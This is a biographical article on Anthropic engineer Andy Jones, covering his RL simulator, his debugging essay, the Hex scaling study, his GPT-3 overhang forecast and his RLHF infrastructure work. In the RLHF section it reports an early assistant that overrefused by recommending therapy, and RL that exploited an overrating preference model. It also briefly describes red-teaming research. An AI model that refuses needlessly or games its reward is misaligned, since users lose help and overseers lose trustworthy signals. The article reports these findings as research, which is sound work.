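# Andy Jones: from independent reinforcement learning research to Anthropic

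## What did Andy Jones do before turning to AI safety?

Andy Jones is a British engineer and researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. Jones joined in 2021 as one of Anthropic's first research hires, after working alone, outside any university or company, and with no doctorate on record. This is an unusual route into a leading AI company, and most of the work Jones did along the way is public.

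A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) or Anthropic's Claude. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and training rewards the actions that lead to good outcomes. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations. Most of it happens on graphics processors (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor (CPU) does only a few at a time but handles complicated, branching instructions better. AI safety is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing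 serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend.

### Education and early jobs

There is little evidence about Jones's early career. Most of it comes from Humantic AI's *Andy J*, a data broker's career profile, and such profiles are at best a starting point for further research. It gives only the initial of the surname, but the job title, employer and focus on RL match Jones's.

Humantic AI lists a Master of Arts for Jones from the University of Edinburgh, 2008 to 2012, where an MA is normally a four-year undergraduate degree. It also lists two jobs after that. He spent a year from June 2014 as a machine learning engineer at Biosignatures, analysing biomedical images, and worked from September 2015 to February 2019 as a researcher at the trading firm GSA Capital, researching machine learning for futures trading.

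Jones's personal website lists no degree and no employer before Anthropic, but one old project there matches the profile's Biosignatures job in subject and date. Around 2014, Jones used deep neural networks to segment DNA microarrays, slides dotted with thousands of tiny spots of DNA. The brightness of a spot after an experiment indicates how active a gene is, but first the boundary between each spot and the background has to be marked. Jones automated that slow step.

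There is no such support for GSA Capital, though Jones's site does include a small package of statistical tests that stay valid when data points are correlated over time and unevenly noisy. These problems are common with market prices, but many people outside finance face them too.

The profile lists Jones only as "retired" from March 2019 to March 2021. Humantic AI also mentions an undated period of learning software engineering and machine learning at home, which could fall within these two years or in the unexplained gap between Edinburgh and Biosignatures. The evidence is firmer from mid-2020, because the work itself is dated. The citation file for Jones's RL simulator, megastep, is dated 7 July 2020, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives a London address for Jones and no institution.

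Jones's lack of a doctorate probably mattered less at Anthropic than it would have elsewhere. When he later surveyed the company's 24 technical staff, 12 had PhDs, none of them in machine learning.

### megastep: a million frames a second

An RL agent learns from its own experience. In each round, the environment produces an observation, the agent's neural network picks an action, and the environment computes what happens next and the reward. A training run may repeat this millions or billions of times. The network usually runs on a GPU, while the simulator, which is ordinary software full of special cases, traditionally runs on a CPU, so data has to move from one chip to the other and back in every round.

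That trip is slow. *Optimizing Data Collection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, traces RL's long training times to the number of samples that simulators must supply, and finds that CPU simulators add a high overhead by switching back and forth. The delay is worse when the simulator and learner are on different machines in a datacentre. There the learner waits more than 10,000 nanoseconds (a hundred-thousandth of a second) to fetch experience, according to Google Research's *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine*. A GPU that does ten trillion operations a second could do a hundred million in that time.

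With megastep, Jones ran both the simulation and the neural network on the GPU. According to Jones (2020), *megastep* helps researchers build environments that run at a million frames a second on a single consumer card. It simulates all the worlds together instead of running each as a separate program. Large arrays in the GPU's memory hold the position, direction and other properties of every agent in every world. To move the agents, the GPU adds the array of velocities to the array of positions, then checks all the new positions against all the walls. It draws every agent's view in the same way. The observations and the network's chosen actions stay in the GPU's memory, where the network and the simulator can use them directly.

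This scheme is fast because it runs many worlds at once, and it loses that speed when there are few. No single world runs especially fast. If 4,000 worlds advance together, a million frames a second requires only 250 steps a second, or four milliseconds per step. Dalton, Frosio and Garland (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation*, measured this effect on an earlier system that ran old Atari games on a GPU. For pure emulation of up to 128 games at once, the CPU was more efficient, because so few games left most of the GPU idle. With 4,096 copies, the GPU reached 155,000 frames a second on the game Riverraid but only 41,000 on UpNDown. The gap is probably because GPUs execute calculations in groups that must all follow the same instruction, so copies of a game that keep branching into different situations have to wait for each other.

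So a fast GPU environment has to be simple and uniform, which limits what megastep can simulate. Its worlds are flat floor plans with straight walls. An agent sees a single horizontal row of pixels, on the reasoning that a building holds more of interest from side to side than from floor to ceiling. For each pixel, the GPU finds which wall a straight line from the agent hits first. This calculation takes little compute and has the same form in every world.

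That is enough for studying how agents explore a building or chase each other around it, but not for simulating stairs or a robot hand picking up a cup. To run an existing game in megastep, a researcher first has to rewrite its rules as operations on arrays. What an agent learns from a strip of pixels may also fail to carry over to a richer world, so the million frames are most useful to researchers who are studying the learning method and don't much mind what the world looks like. The figure covers only simulation, and a training run is slower because it also has to update the network.

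Few people seem to have adopted the tool. Its public code is at version 0.1 and has about 140 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Others have since reached higher speeds. PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* can train an agent at up to four million steps a second, including network updates, on one much newer consumer graphics card.

### Finding the bug

A fast simulator is little use if the learning program contains a mistake, and mistakes in RL programs can be surprisingly hard to detect. Jones wrote about this problem in the essay "Debugging Reinforcement Learning Systems", which has probably reached more people than megastep.

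Most software fails at or near the line that is wrong. An RL system is a loop, so a wrong number in one component affects the agent's choices, the experience it collects and everything it learns next. By the time anyone notices, every part looks a bit off. The results are also noisy. Two runs of identical, correct code can end with quite different scores because of luck early on, so a poor score may not indicate a bug. Bugs also often don't cause a crash. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for diagnosing these faults, likewise found that they often cause odd behaviour without any explicit failure.

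Jones's first piece of advice is to assume there is a bug. When an agent fails to learn, people like to try a bigger network or adjust the training settings, since either might work and neither requires admitting a mistake. In Jones's experience, the cause is usually a bug. Adjusting the settings can even make matters worse if a lucky choice hides the bug for a while.

The most useful technique in the essay is the probe environment, a toy world so small that the programmer knows the right answer beforehand. The agent can be split into a policy, which chooses actions, and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The training procedure uses that prediction to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Jones's probes test these parts in order, each adding one new requirement.

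| Probe environment | What a correct agent learns | Where to look if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One action, one step; the observation is always 0 and the reward always 1 | The value is 1 | The error calculation for the value, or the routine that adjusts the parameters |
| One action, one step; the observation is +1 or −1 at random, and the reward equals it | The value equals the observation | The path by which corrections travel back through the network |
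| One action, two steps; the observation is 0, then 1, with a reward of 1 at the end | The value at the first step is slightly below 1 | The handling of delayed rewards |
| Two actions, one step; one action earns +1 and the other −1 | Always pick the better action | The code that updates the policy |

If the third probe uses a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of the same reward now. V(0) is the value when the agent sees a 0, and V(1) is the value when it sees a 1. The reward arrives straight after the 1, so V(1) = 1. The 0 comes a step earlier and brings no reward, so V(0) = 0.9 × V(1) = 0.9.

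Suppose an indexing mistake makes the code look up the value of the current observation instead of the next one. The last step has no next observation, so V(1) is still 1. At the first step, the code now enforces V(0) = 0.9 × V(0), which is true only when V(0) is zero. The agent therefore settles on values of 0 and 1 instead of the correct 0.9 and 1. It still passes the first two probes, because those last only one step. The bug must therefore be in the few lines of code that carry reward backwards in time.

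The whole test takes seconds. In a full-size game, the same mistake would produce an agent that pursues immediate rewards and ignores later ones, which looks much like an agent that needs more training.

Jones also recommends recording far more than the score, including the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. With four actions available, an untrained agent's entropy should start near the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39, and fall gradually as the agent comes to favour some actions. If the entropy drops to zero almost at once, the agent has settled on one action before learning which are good, and if it never changes, the policy is not learning.

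The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is a much worse guide in RL than in the rest of machine learning, because the agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from. The loss may rise because the agent has discovered a new source of reward, or fall because the agent is stuck where everything is easy to predict. Jones warns against reading much into it.

An agent can pass every probe and still fail on a real task, because the reward is too rare to find by chance or because the task needs a long memory. But passing the probes lets the programmer rule out many mundane explanations for the failure. AgileRL, an RL software library, includes ready-made probes for one or several agents, and its guide *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* recommends Jones's essay.

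### Smaller tools and a small budget

Jones's other independent work was smaller. It includes a proof of the policy gradient theorem, which lets a program improve its policy from samples of play, without a formula for how the environment responds. Mathematicians had proved the theorem long before, but Jones wanted a proof with less algebra. Jones also promoted an RL server on the chat service Discord as a single meeting place for people in the field.

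Several of the smaller tools look like by-products of running experiments at home. One controls the fans on GPUs in a Linux machine with no monitor attached. Another automatically sends the code in a programmer's working folder to remote machines, so that using them feels like using one's own. A short guide explains how to plot the numbers that were in memory when a program crashed, so that a programmer can find out what went wrong without running it again.

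This work showed that Jones could run many experiments on little money, though none of it was on AI safety or involved large models. Jones soon used that skill in the 2021 study of the board game Hex. As with megastep, Jones ran both the rules of the game and the agent's search for moves on the GPU, and kept about 32,000 boards in play at once. Training some 200 models took about 500 GPU-hours on rented consumer cards, or roughly three weeks on a single card.

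## How did GPT-3, a forum post and a board-game study lead to Anthropic?

OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, the consensus at first was that OpenAI had wasted a huge amount of compute on moderately better test scores. Gwern disagreed, arguing in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks gain new abilities as they get more data and compute, and that GPT-3 had not run into the diminishing returns many people expected.

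Jones came round to this view within days. The words "AI anxiety" first appear in Jones's diary on 3 June, with a link to Gwern's May newsletter. Jones mentioned this later that summer on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and complained that much AI safety work seemed to suit a hypothetical kind of AI better than the kind companies were building. In another LessWrong comment, Jones explained the worry by comparing AI to corporations, which Jones said were already superhuman intelligences. People tell corporations to do what shareholders want and then dislike many of the results, Jones wrote, and AI could do the same a thousand times faster.

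### The overhang argument

In July 2020 Jones made a forecast based on this worry in a LessWrong post called *Are we in an AI overhang?* An overhang is a state in which people could already build far more powerful AI with existing money and hardware, but nobody has tried. When somebody does try, AI suddenly becomes much more capable than people expected, and safety researchers have little time to prepare. Jones thought that within months GPT-3 would prompt companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger.

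Jones argued that large technology companies could afford to train a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 cost about $5m in compute and, by Jones's guess, another $10m in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20bn a year on research and development and another $20bn on buildings and equipment, which Jones rounded down to $100bn a year for the three together. At GPT-3's price, 100 times the compute would cost $500m, or half a percent of that total. Jones thought even $1bn was plausible, because the self-driving company Waymo was raising $2bn at a time for a technology much further from market.

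Compute could also get cheaper. It is usually measured here in petaflop/s-days, each being the amount of calculation a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second. Jones estimated the price for two Nvidia graphics cards by spreading the cost of each card over one year of use.

| | V100 (datacentre card) | RTX 2080 Ti (gaming card) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Operations per second | 30 trillion | 125 trillion |
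| Cards needed for one petaflop/s | about 33 | 8 |
| Cost per day over a year | about $910 | about $22 |
| Jones's rounded figure per petaflop/s-day | $1,000 | $25 |

GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so its compute would cost $3.6m at the higher price, not far from the $5m estimate, and $90,000 at the lower one. The comparison overstates the gaming card's advantage, because its speed includes the tensor cores, circuits specialised for the multiplications neural networks use most, while the V100's speed leaves them out. That accounts for a factor of about four in the fortyfold gap, and the rest is the difference in price. Jones treated the lower price, $25 per petaflop/s-day, as a floor. He strongly suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching it, because otherwise GPT-3 would have come much sooner. His forecast doesn't depend on the lower price, since the big companies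 could afford the jump at the higher one.

Jones then looked for obstacles other than money. Data seemed plentiful. Jones assumed that the ideal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute. GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a model with 1,000 times the compute would need about 32 times as many, or roughly 10 trillion. The world's 130 million books alone would supply that. Running costs also seemed manageable. GPT-3 could write about 500 pages for a dollar, so at 1,000 times the cost a page would be $2.

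Some of the engineering looked harder. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and in the standard design, processing ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute for the step that compares tokens with each other. Linking 500,000 V100s is a very different problem from linking 500. The cards were also scarce. GPT-3 had needed about 1% of what Nvidia sold to datacentres in a quarter, so a project 100 times larger would need the whole quarter's supply. Jones thought all of this was solvable, but conceded that each problem might take longer than a few months, which would be a significant delay for a forecast measured in months.

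There was also some doubt about whether larger models would keep improving. Scaling research suggested that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Jones wondered whether the limit came from testing models on short passages, but added that this might be a misunderstanding of the paper. Another commenter replied that the estimate was very rough, that the break could come anywhere from about 10,000 to a million petaflop/s-days, and that GPT-3 was still exactly on the trend.

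If everything went well, Jones thought spending could support models 100 to 1,000 times larger in the very near term. If such a model was obviously better than people at a wide range of paid work, investment could grow until the largest models took up a substantial share of the world economy. If not, progress would slow to the pace of hardware improvements, and the result would be what Jones called "merely HyperGoogle".

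### What the forecast got wrong

The argument was weakest on whether the people with the money would act on it. Early in the comments, a reader asked why Google, which had invented GPT-3's basic design, had not already trained something larger. Gwern replied that Google's researchers didn't believe in scaling the way OpenAI's did. In Gwern's account, Google Brain was too focused on the short term, and DeepMind expected to rebuild the abilities of the human brain piece by piece.

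Jones doubted that this could last. An executive could easily ask why a competitor had something so valuable, and the bet looked good even to a sceptic. If there was a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back, there was still a 70% chance of being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology, for an outlay of a billion dollars. Another commenter pointed out that carmakers had been very slow to switch to electric cars, even though they could easily have seen for 15 years that these were the future.

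The commenter was closer to the truth. Nine months after the post, when another reader asked what had happened to the 100-times-larger projects, Jones called the post "shrill" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". Jones still believed in the overhang, but persuading people with large budgets had proved much harder than expected. Jones added, "I am not unhappy about this."

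Jones also gave a more personal reason for the mistake. GPT-3 had changed Jones's mind enormously, and Jones had assumed others would react about as strongly. But Jones knew of nobody else who had "dropped everything" to move into AI safety after GPT-3, even among people who seemed primed to do so. People often make this error when forecasting what others will do, and here it affected the timing far more than the arithmetic.

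In the same reply, Jones still saw a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a model ten times larger within 18 months. That narrowly failed to happen. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google's PaLM (April 2022) used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, at nearly 70 times GPT-3's compute, in August 2022, but did not reveal it until March 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra was the first to pass 100 times, in December 2023, nearly three and a half years after the post. The money and hardware for the jump did become available, and larger models kept improving. Jones was right about the size of the jump but expected it years too early.

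### Learning about large problems from small ones

Jones had dropped everything for AI safety but had no laboratory. *86. Andy Jones*, a June 2021 episode of the Towards Data Science Podcast, describes the difficulty for independent safety researchers, who want to know how the largest models behave but can't spend $5m to train one.

Scaling laws offer a way around this. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data or compute. A researcher can train several small models, fit the formula to their results and estimate how a large one would perform. In the Hex study, published in April 2021, Jones asked whether the same approach works for problem size, so that low-compute experiments on small versions of a task could predict how much compute the large versions will take.

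Hex suits the question well. Two players take turns claiming cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. One player always wins, because the only way to block an opponent completely is to connect one's own sides. The rules stay the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the game harder without changing anything else. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

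The agents learned with AlphaZero, a method that DeepMind developed for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. An AlphaZero agent starts with only the rules and plays against itself. For each position, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search guided by these suggestions explores possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the final result of the game, which makes later searches better.

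To compare the agents, Jones had them play each other and gave each an Elo rating. This is a score in which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. If a player is rated D points above an opponent, the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points higher is expected to win 10 games for every loss, or about 91%. These ratings only compare players with each other, so Jones also needed a fixed reference point. MoHex, an existing program, can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which let Jones measure how far each agent fell short of perfect play.

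When Jones plotted the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute, the curves for the different boards had the same basic shape. With very little compute, agents do about as well as random play. Past some threshold, they improve by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute, until they reach perfect play and the curve goes flat.

Suppose two agents are both on the steady part of the curve, and one has had twice as much training compute as the other. A tenfold increase in compute adds 500 points, so a doubling adds 500 × log₁₀ 2, or about 150. By the formula above, a 150-point lead gives an expected win rate of about 70%. Jones rounded this to a rule of thumb that an agent with twice the compute of its opponent wins two games in three.

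Jones noticed that a much simpler game gives almost the same result. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute of their opponent draws two of every three numbers, so they win two-thirds of the time. Perhaps compute similarly gives an agent a pool of strategies, and the agent with the best strategy wins. The match isn't exact, because a player with ten times the compute would win 91% of the random-number games, while a 500 Elo advantage implies a win rate of about 95%. Jones acknowledged that the resemblance might be a coincidence.

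The main result is that each step up in board size, say from 6×6 to 7×7, multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. The six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 together multiply it by about 7⁶, or nearly 118,000. If the pattern continued, an 11×11 board, a common size for human players, would take about 49 times as much compute as a 9×9 board.

Because the curves shift regularly, Jones could fit a formula to the small boards and use it to predict the curve for a larger one. The error shrank rapidly with each additional board size in the fit. The method is useful to researchers on a small budget because they may be able to skip the largest board, which accounts for most of the cost.

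### Training longer or thinking longer

An AlphaZero agent also uses compute when it plays, to search possible moves. Compute used to run a trained model is called test-time compute. In the main experiments, agents searched 64 positions before every move. Jones then varied that number and found that an agent with less training can make up for it by searching more. For each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well with about 15 times less test-time compute, until it was searching only a single position.

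Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much people will use the agent. If training takes T compute and all the games the agent will ever play take U in test-time compute, training ten times as long adds 9T and saves fourteen-fifteenths of U. The two are equal when U is about 9.6T. An agent that will play only a few games should train less and search more, while one that will play millions should train longer. Companies that train language models and then run them for huge numbers of users now face the same choice.

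Carrying the figure of 15 over to language models would be a mistake, however. Jones studied one game and one algorithm, on boards smaller than people usually play on. Hex has fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner, and a simulator can supply as many games as the agent needs. Few real-world tasks are like that. There is also a limit to how well anyone can play Hex, but it's unclear what it would mean to write a perfect report.

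Later research supports the general idea more than the particular numbers. *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an OpenAI paper that Jones had cited as forthcoming, appeared in early 2023. In many RL tasks, the reward doesn't rise smoothly with training, because an agent may get nothing for a long time and then suddenly succeed. Jones had avoided this problem by using Elo ratings. The paper instead rated an agent by the smallest amount of compute that could achieve its score. On that measure, performance again improved in a regular way with model size and experience.

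Test-time compute became far more prominent after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. By 2025 people were citing Jones's Hex results in debates about how far such models could improve. In Hex, ten times more training compute had improved play as much as 15 times more test-time compute. The published results for language models looked much less favourable to training. One analysis found that ten times more RL compute gave the same improvement as only three times more test-time compute. On this estimate, matching a hundredfold increase in test-time compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

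These figures can both be right. The Hex agents learned everything from RL, while a language model has already learned a great deal from text before RL begins, so the extra RL may have less left to add. The 2025 figure is also fairly shaky because it comes from comparing public models that differ in their underlying networks, later training and test settings, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of RL. AI companies may also have better unpublished methods. The two kinds of compute overlap too, because a company can have a model think for a long time and then train the next one on its best answers. Across these cases, training and test-time compute seem to be partly interchangeable, at a rate that researchers have to measure separately for each kind of system.

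### From the paper to the job

A grant from Survival and Flourishing, which funds work on humanity's long-term survival, paid for the Hex study. In the paper, Jones thanked Jared Kaplan for suggesting the experiment on trading training compute against test-time compute. Kaplan had led the 2020 research on scaling laws for language models that the overhang post relied on, and had co-founded Anthropic a few months earlier.

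The paper's first version is dated 7 April 2021, and a revision followed on 15 April. Humantic AI, a data broker, dates the start of Jones's job at Anthropic to the same month. The reply calling the overhang post shrill also dates from about then. But the podcast description from June still introduces Jones as an independent researcher. The host may have recorded the interview before Jones took the job, or Jones may have kept quiet about it, since Anthropic did not announce itself until late May. Humantic AI's date could also be wrong. Spring or early summer of 2021 is a safer estimate than April.

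The paper probably helped Jones get the job. Kaplan knew about the study before it came out and thought enough of it to propose an experiment. The study also showed that Jones could take a question about scaling from idea to clear result, which would be valuable to a new company that planned to train large models. But the acknowledgement proves only that Kaplan and Jones had been in contact. They may already have been discussing a job, in which case Kaplan's suggestion was advice to a future colleague. Jones's RL tools and essay on debugging were also public, and a company hiring for RL could have been just as interested in those.

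## What has Jones worked on at Anthropic, and why the appeal for engineers?

Anthropic gives both engineers and researchers the title "member of technical staff", so the title is little guide to what any of them does. In an account from April 2024 or earlier, Jones describes working as an "engineer-researcher" who moves between projects as needed, and lists four: much of the early RL infrastructure, the sandboxing infrastructure, leading the multimodal effort, and training big models.

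RL infrastructure is the software that trains a language model by trial and error. It runs the same training loop that Jones sped up with megastep, but a language model is so large that it has to run on many chips at once.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a model can run code without reaching anything it could damage. A model learning to program has to run its programs, and some of them will delete files or try to connect to the internet. Anthropic has advertised for an *Infrastructure Engineer, Sandboxing* to build and scale systems in which researchers can safely run AI-generated code.

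Multimodal models handle other kinds of data, such as images, as well as text. Jones gives no details of that project.

Training big models mostly means pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Anthropic advertises work on the team that pretrains its production models as a mix of performance optimisation, hardware debugging, experimental design and launch coordination, with problems that "can't wait for tomorrow". Jones seems to have stayed in this area. A mid-2026 copy of the Humantic AI profile lists Jones's work as "pretraining science and pretraining infra" and includes Jones's joke about holding Anthropic's record for the most bugs written.

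### Turning preferences into a reward

The RL infrastructure is the best documented of the four projects, because Anthropic published research that used it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained a chat assistant that was a forerunner of Claude. Jones was the second of 31 authors.

A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as answering a question well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those preferences into a reward for training the model.

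First, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model, which offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations the workers asked for help and picked the better reply. In others they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm. The workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

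Next, the researchers trained a second network, the preference model, to give the better reply a higher score. If replies A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

A one-point lead in preference score means a 73% chance of being preferred. This uses the Elo formula from the Hex study on a different scale, with one point equal to about 174 Elo.

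Finally, the language model itself became the RL agent. It saw a prompt and wrote a reply, and the preference model's score was the reward. The researchers subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from the original model:

total reward = preference score − 0.001 × D

D measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the original model's. D was usually below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unnecessary.

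According to the paper's contribution notes, Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the infrastructure for RL on large language models, including its plotting and monitoring systems. They also implemented PPO, the algorithm that adjusts the model in small steps, and helped design and debug the whole process. Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, and Jared Kaplan conceived and led the project and wrote the paper.

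The monitoring was probably as important as the rest. The paper mentions an earlier accident in which researchers training GPT-2 on human preferences got a plus or minus sign wrong, so their model learned to write negative text in natural language. Nothing crashed, and Jones had warned about this kind of failure in his debugging essay.

### The weekly loop

A preference model is only reliable on replies like those it learned from. As the assistant improves, its replies become better than nearly all of those examples, and the preference model's scores become less reliable. RL makes this worse because it rewards replies that the preference model overrates.

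To measure the problem, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one model and scored its replies with the other. The two models' scores were similar for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the assistant higher scores than the other did.

To address this, they kept collecting data from better assistants. Roughly once a week, for about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their newest models, added these comparisons to the old ones, and used the combined data to train a new preference model and assistant. RL tends to make a model's replies less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data diverse.

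The weekly models did better with crowdworkers, but they also had more data and improved settings, so the researchers ran a fairer test. They trained two assistants on equal amounts of data, about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the earliest model, and the other used an even mix from the earliest, intermediate and weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second, so the loop helped.

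### What the training did to the model

The main finding was that RLHF made large models more capable as well as better behaved. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on almost every standard test when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. Small models lost ability. Many people had expected this loss, called an "alignment tax", from training a model to behave as its makers intended.

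This result is awkward for anyone who wants to study large models using small ones, as Jones had done with Hex, where results on small boards predicted results on large boards well. A researcher with only small language models would have concluded that safety training makes models worse, and Bai and colleagues warn against this kind of extrapolation.

The assistant also had obvious faults. Early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed the way they had collected the data. Workers in the harm conversations always picked the worse reply, so the model learned what to avoid and could easily score well by refusing, but it had no examples of thoughtful answers to bad requests.

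The preference model was also unreliable on facts. In one test it scored a confident, subtly wrong explanation of American presidential elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". People make the same mistake when they can't spot the error, so collecting more of their preferences may not fix it. Jones has since called RLHF the "third worst way" to align an AI, after prompting and fine-tuning. Jones also worked on an earlier Anthropic paper about those two methods.

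### From human feedback to AI feedback

Anthropic soon replaced part of the human feedback with feedback from a model. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) drew up roughly ten principles in plain English and had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies in light of them. A model then judged which of two replies better fitted a principle. These judgements replaced the human comparisons for harm, though people still compared replies for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to those trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never dodged a question. Jones and Ndousse again built the core RL infrastructure, this time with Shauna Kravec and Dawn Drain, and Jones helped with evaluations and the computing cluster. Kaplan developed the main ideas in discussion with others.

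For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make language models misbehave, and published the 38,961 attempts. They found that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend. People carried out the attacks, although Jones has described this as early work on automated red-teaming. The paper lists Jones as a core contributor, and its notes credit Jones and Ndousse with the infrastructure used to train the RLHF models.

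Human preferences are now one of several sources of feedback in Claude's training. In an advert online in January 2026, Anthropic sought a researcher to work on RLHF and on grading by language models, including grading against written rubrics. In another advert from that month, Anthropic described using RL to improve code generation and reasoning. Code suits RL because a program can often check the result. Anthropic has also changed the principles for Claude, publishing a new constitution in 2026 that is listed in Gwern's *‘Claude-4 AI’ directory*.

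### Why safety needed engineers

Within a few months of Jones joining Anthropic, it became clear that this kind of research needed more engineers. In November 2021, Jones published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers try to work out how to do the most good.

Jones argued that before GPT-3, safety researchers could mostly only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. GPT-3 wasn't dangerous in that way, but it plausibly had early versions of the same problems, so researchers could now test solutions on a real system. These experiments run on custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size, and Jones wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work. Several other organisations had told Jones the same.

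Jones also argued that research and engineering were merging. If even the prototype takes serious engineering, there is no clear point at which researchers can hand the work to engineers. Jones pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting the protocol its programs use to call each other. Many engineers, though, expect researchers to do the inventing and leave them messy prototypes to clean up, so they apply for research jobs and do badly on criteria that don't suit them.

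Jones said that readers who wondered whether they were good enough should apply if, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library such as PyTorch. Experience in machine learning was welcome but not essential.

Jones's survey of Anthropic's 24 technical staff supports that last point. Twelve had PhDs, nine of them in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Computer science was the most common background among the other 12, and one person had a GED, the American alternative to a high-school diploma. Anthropic hired two people with machine learning PhDs soon afterwards. Jones thought the company was too unusual to represent the wider field, but saw it as part of a shift towards experiments. The survey shows that Anthropic was willing to hire people without machine learning PhDs, though not that they did better work than specialists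 would have.

### Who could answer the appeal?

Several readers wanted to help but couldn't. One, a self-taught web programmer, had spent four years trying to enter the field, and felt that people in it kept announcing an emergency but accepted only the best programmers who could live near San Francisco. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had just received 500 applications for 30 places on a training course. Many people seemed willing to do the work, but too few were already trained.

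Jones had planned a second post on how to reach the required standard but found it much harder to write than expected. In the comments, Jones estimated that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time study. Great software engineering was harder to define. Jones and others had tried but felt they were focusing on details and missing the overall picture, which leaves a rejected applicant without much to work on.

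A reply on LessWrong, written on Anthropic's behalf and presumably by Jones, confirmed that the jobs were in person. On the other forum, Jones said staff had to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco. Jones conceded that this "certainly loses us some talent", but Anthropic thought the benefit to its culture was worth it. The company sponsored visas, which helped people who could move, but not people like the parent who could only work part-time from home. By 2024 Jones was living in Washington, DC, and travelling regularly to San Francisco.

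Another complaint was about the second half of Jones's test, which asks for the person's thoughts on AI and the future. One commenter warned that this rewards fluent talkers. The commenter argued that a smaller employer will meet many people who speak well but code badly, because richer technology companies already turn them away, and that these people could now rehearse their answer. The reply was that engineers should ask themselves the question and that Anthropic did not use it to judge applicants. That answers most of the objection, but Jones's post also mentions giving the test to people met "out and about", and someone who makes a poor impression there may never apply.

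Ought, an organisation building a research assistant called Elicit, replied in 2022 that the appeal was too narrow. It said AI safety also needed product managers, designers and web developers, because people have to be able to see how an AI system reached its answer. Ought was working on a tool that displays each step of a long chain of reasoning, and making that display readable is a design problem. Each organisation was recommending the kind of people it was hiring at the time. The two claims are compatible, since Jones was describing what it takes to run experiments on a model, while Ought was describing what it takes to make one that people can check.

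### Does the work reduce risk?

Jones's post assumes that the work is valuable, but one commenter questioned this. The commenter said that some people, including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, thought OpenAI had made AI more dangerous, and asked why anyone should expect work at such a company to reduce risk overall. Another reader answered that it depends on whether the benefit of the safety research outweighs how much it speeds up the race between companies.

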